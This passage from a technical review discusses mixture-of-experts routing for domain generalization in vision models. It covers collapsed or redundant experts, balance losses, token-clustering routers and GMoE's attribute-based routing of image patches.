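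None of these rules can make up for knowledge that all the experts lack. D3G averaged 77.5 per cent accuracy on an artificial task whose correct decision boundary rotates from domain to domain, compared with 44.0 per cent for ordinary training. However, it failed in test domains that had no training domain nearby.

### Collapsed experts and routing by style

A router is of little use if all the experts compute the same thing, or if one expert receives every input. The routing figures of Nguyen, Tran and colleagues suggest that MESSI sent every input to one expert on PACS. Park and Park (2025) address the problem of identical experts in *How Many Experts Are Enough?*. Their method adds experts during training by copying existing ones, so each copy starts out almost identical to its original. A penalty on the similarity of their routing vectors then encourages the router to send them different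 inputs. The method also briefly switches off a recently added expert and removes it if the loss does not rise.

That check can find redundant experts on the training data, but it cannot show whether the remaining ones will be useful in an unseen domain. A balance loss has the same limitation, because a router can divide photographs and sketches evenly between two experts and still send every watercolour to one of them. *Token-Level Prompt Mixture with Parameter-Free Routing for Federated Domain Generalization* (Gong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead builds balance into the routing by grouping the parts of each input into clusters of limited size before assigning them to experts. This prevents one expert from receiving everything, but an even division may not be best for a particular picture.

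Routers can also group inputs by style when the experts differ in content. Li, Shen and colleagues expect the usual linear router to do this, because a clip-art elephant may resemble other clip art more than it resembles a photographed elephant. Their model, GMoE, instead compares the direction of each patch's features with a learned vector for each expert. They liken these vectors to a codebook of visual attributes.

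On pictures of birds in four styles, one of the six experts mainly handled heads and crowns, another breasts and bellies, and a third backs and tails. This suggests routing by content, but the pictures came from the training set, so they do not show that the same division holds in an unseen style.

Two other experts consistently received patches of background. Routing by content can therefore send the sea to a suitable expert, but it doesn't settle how much weight the classifier should give the sea as evidence of a fish. When experts correspond to domains, by contrast, style is often the best clue to which expert fits, and in a new style that clue may be missing or misleading.
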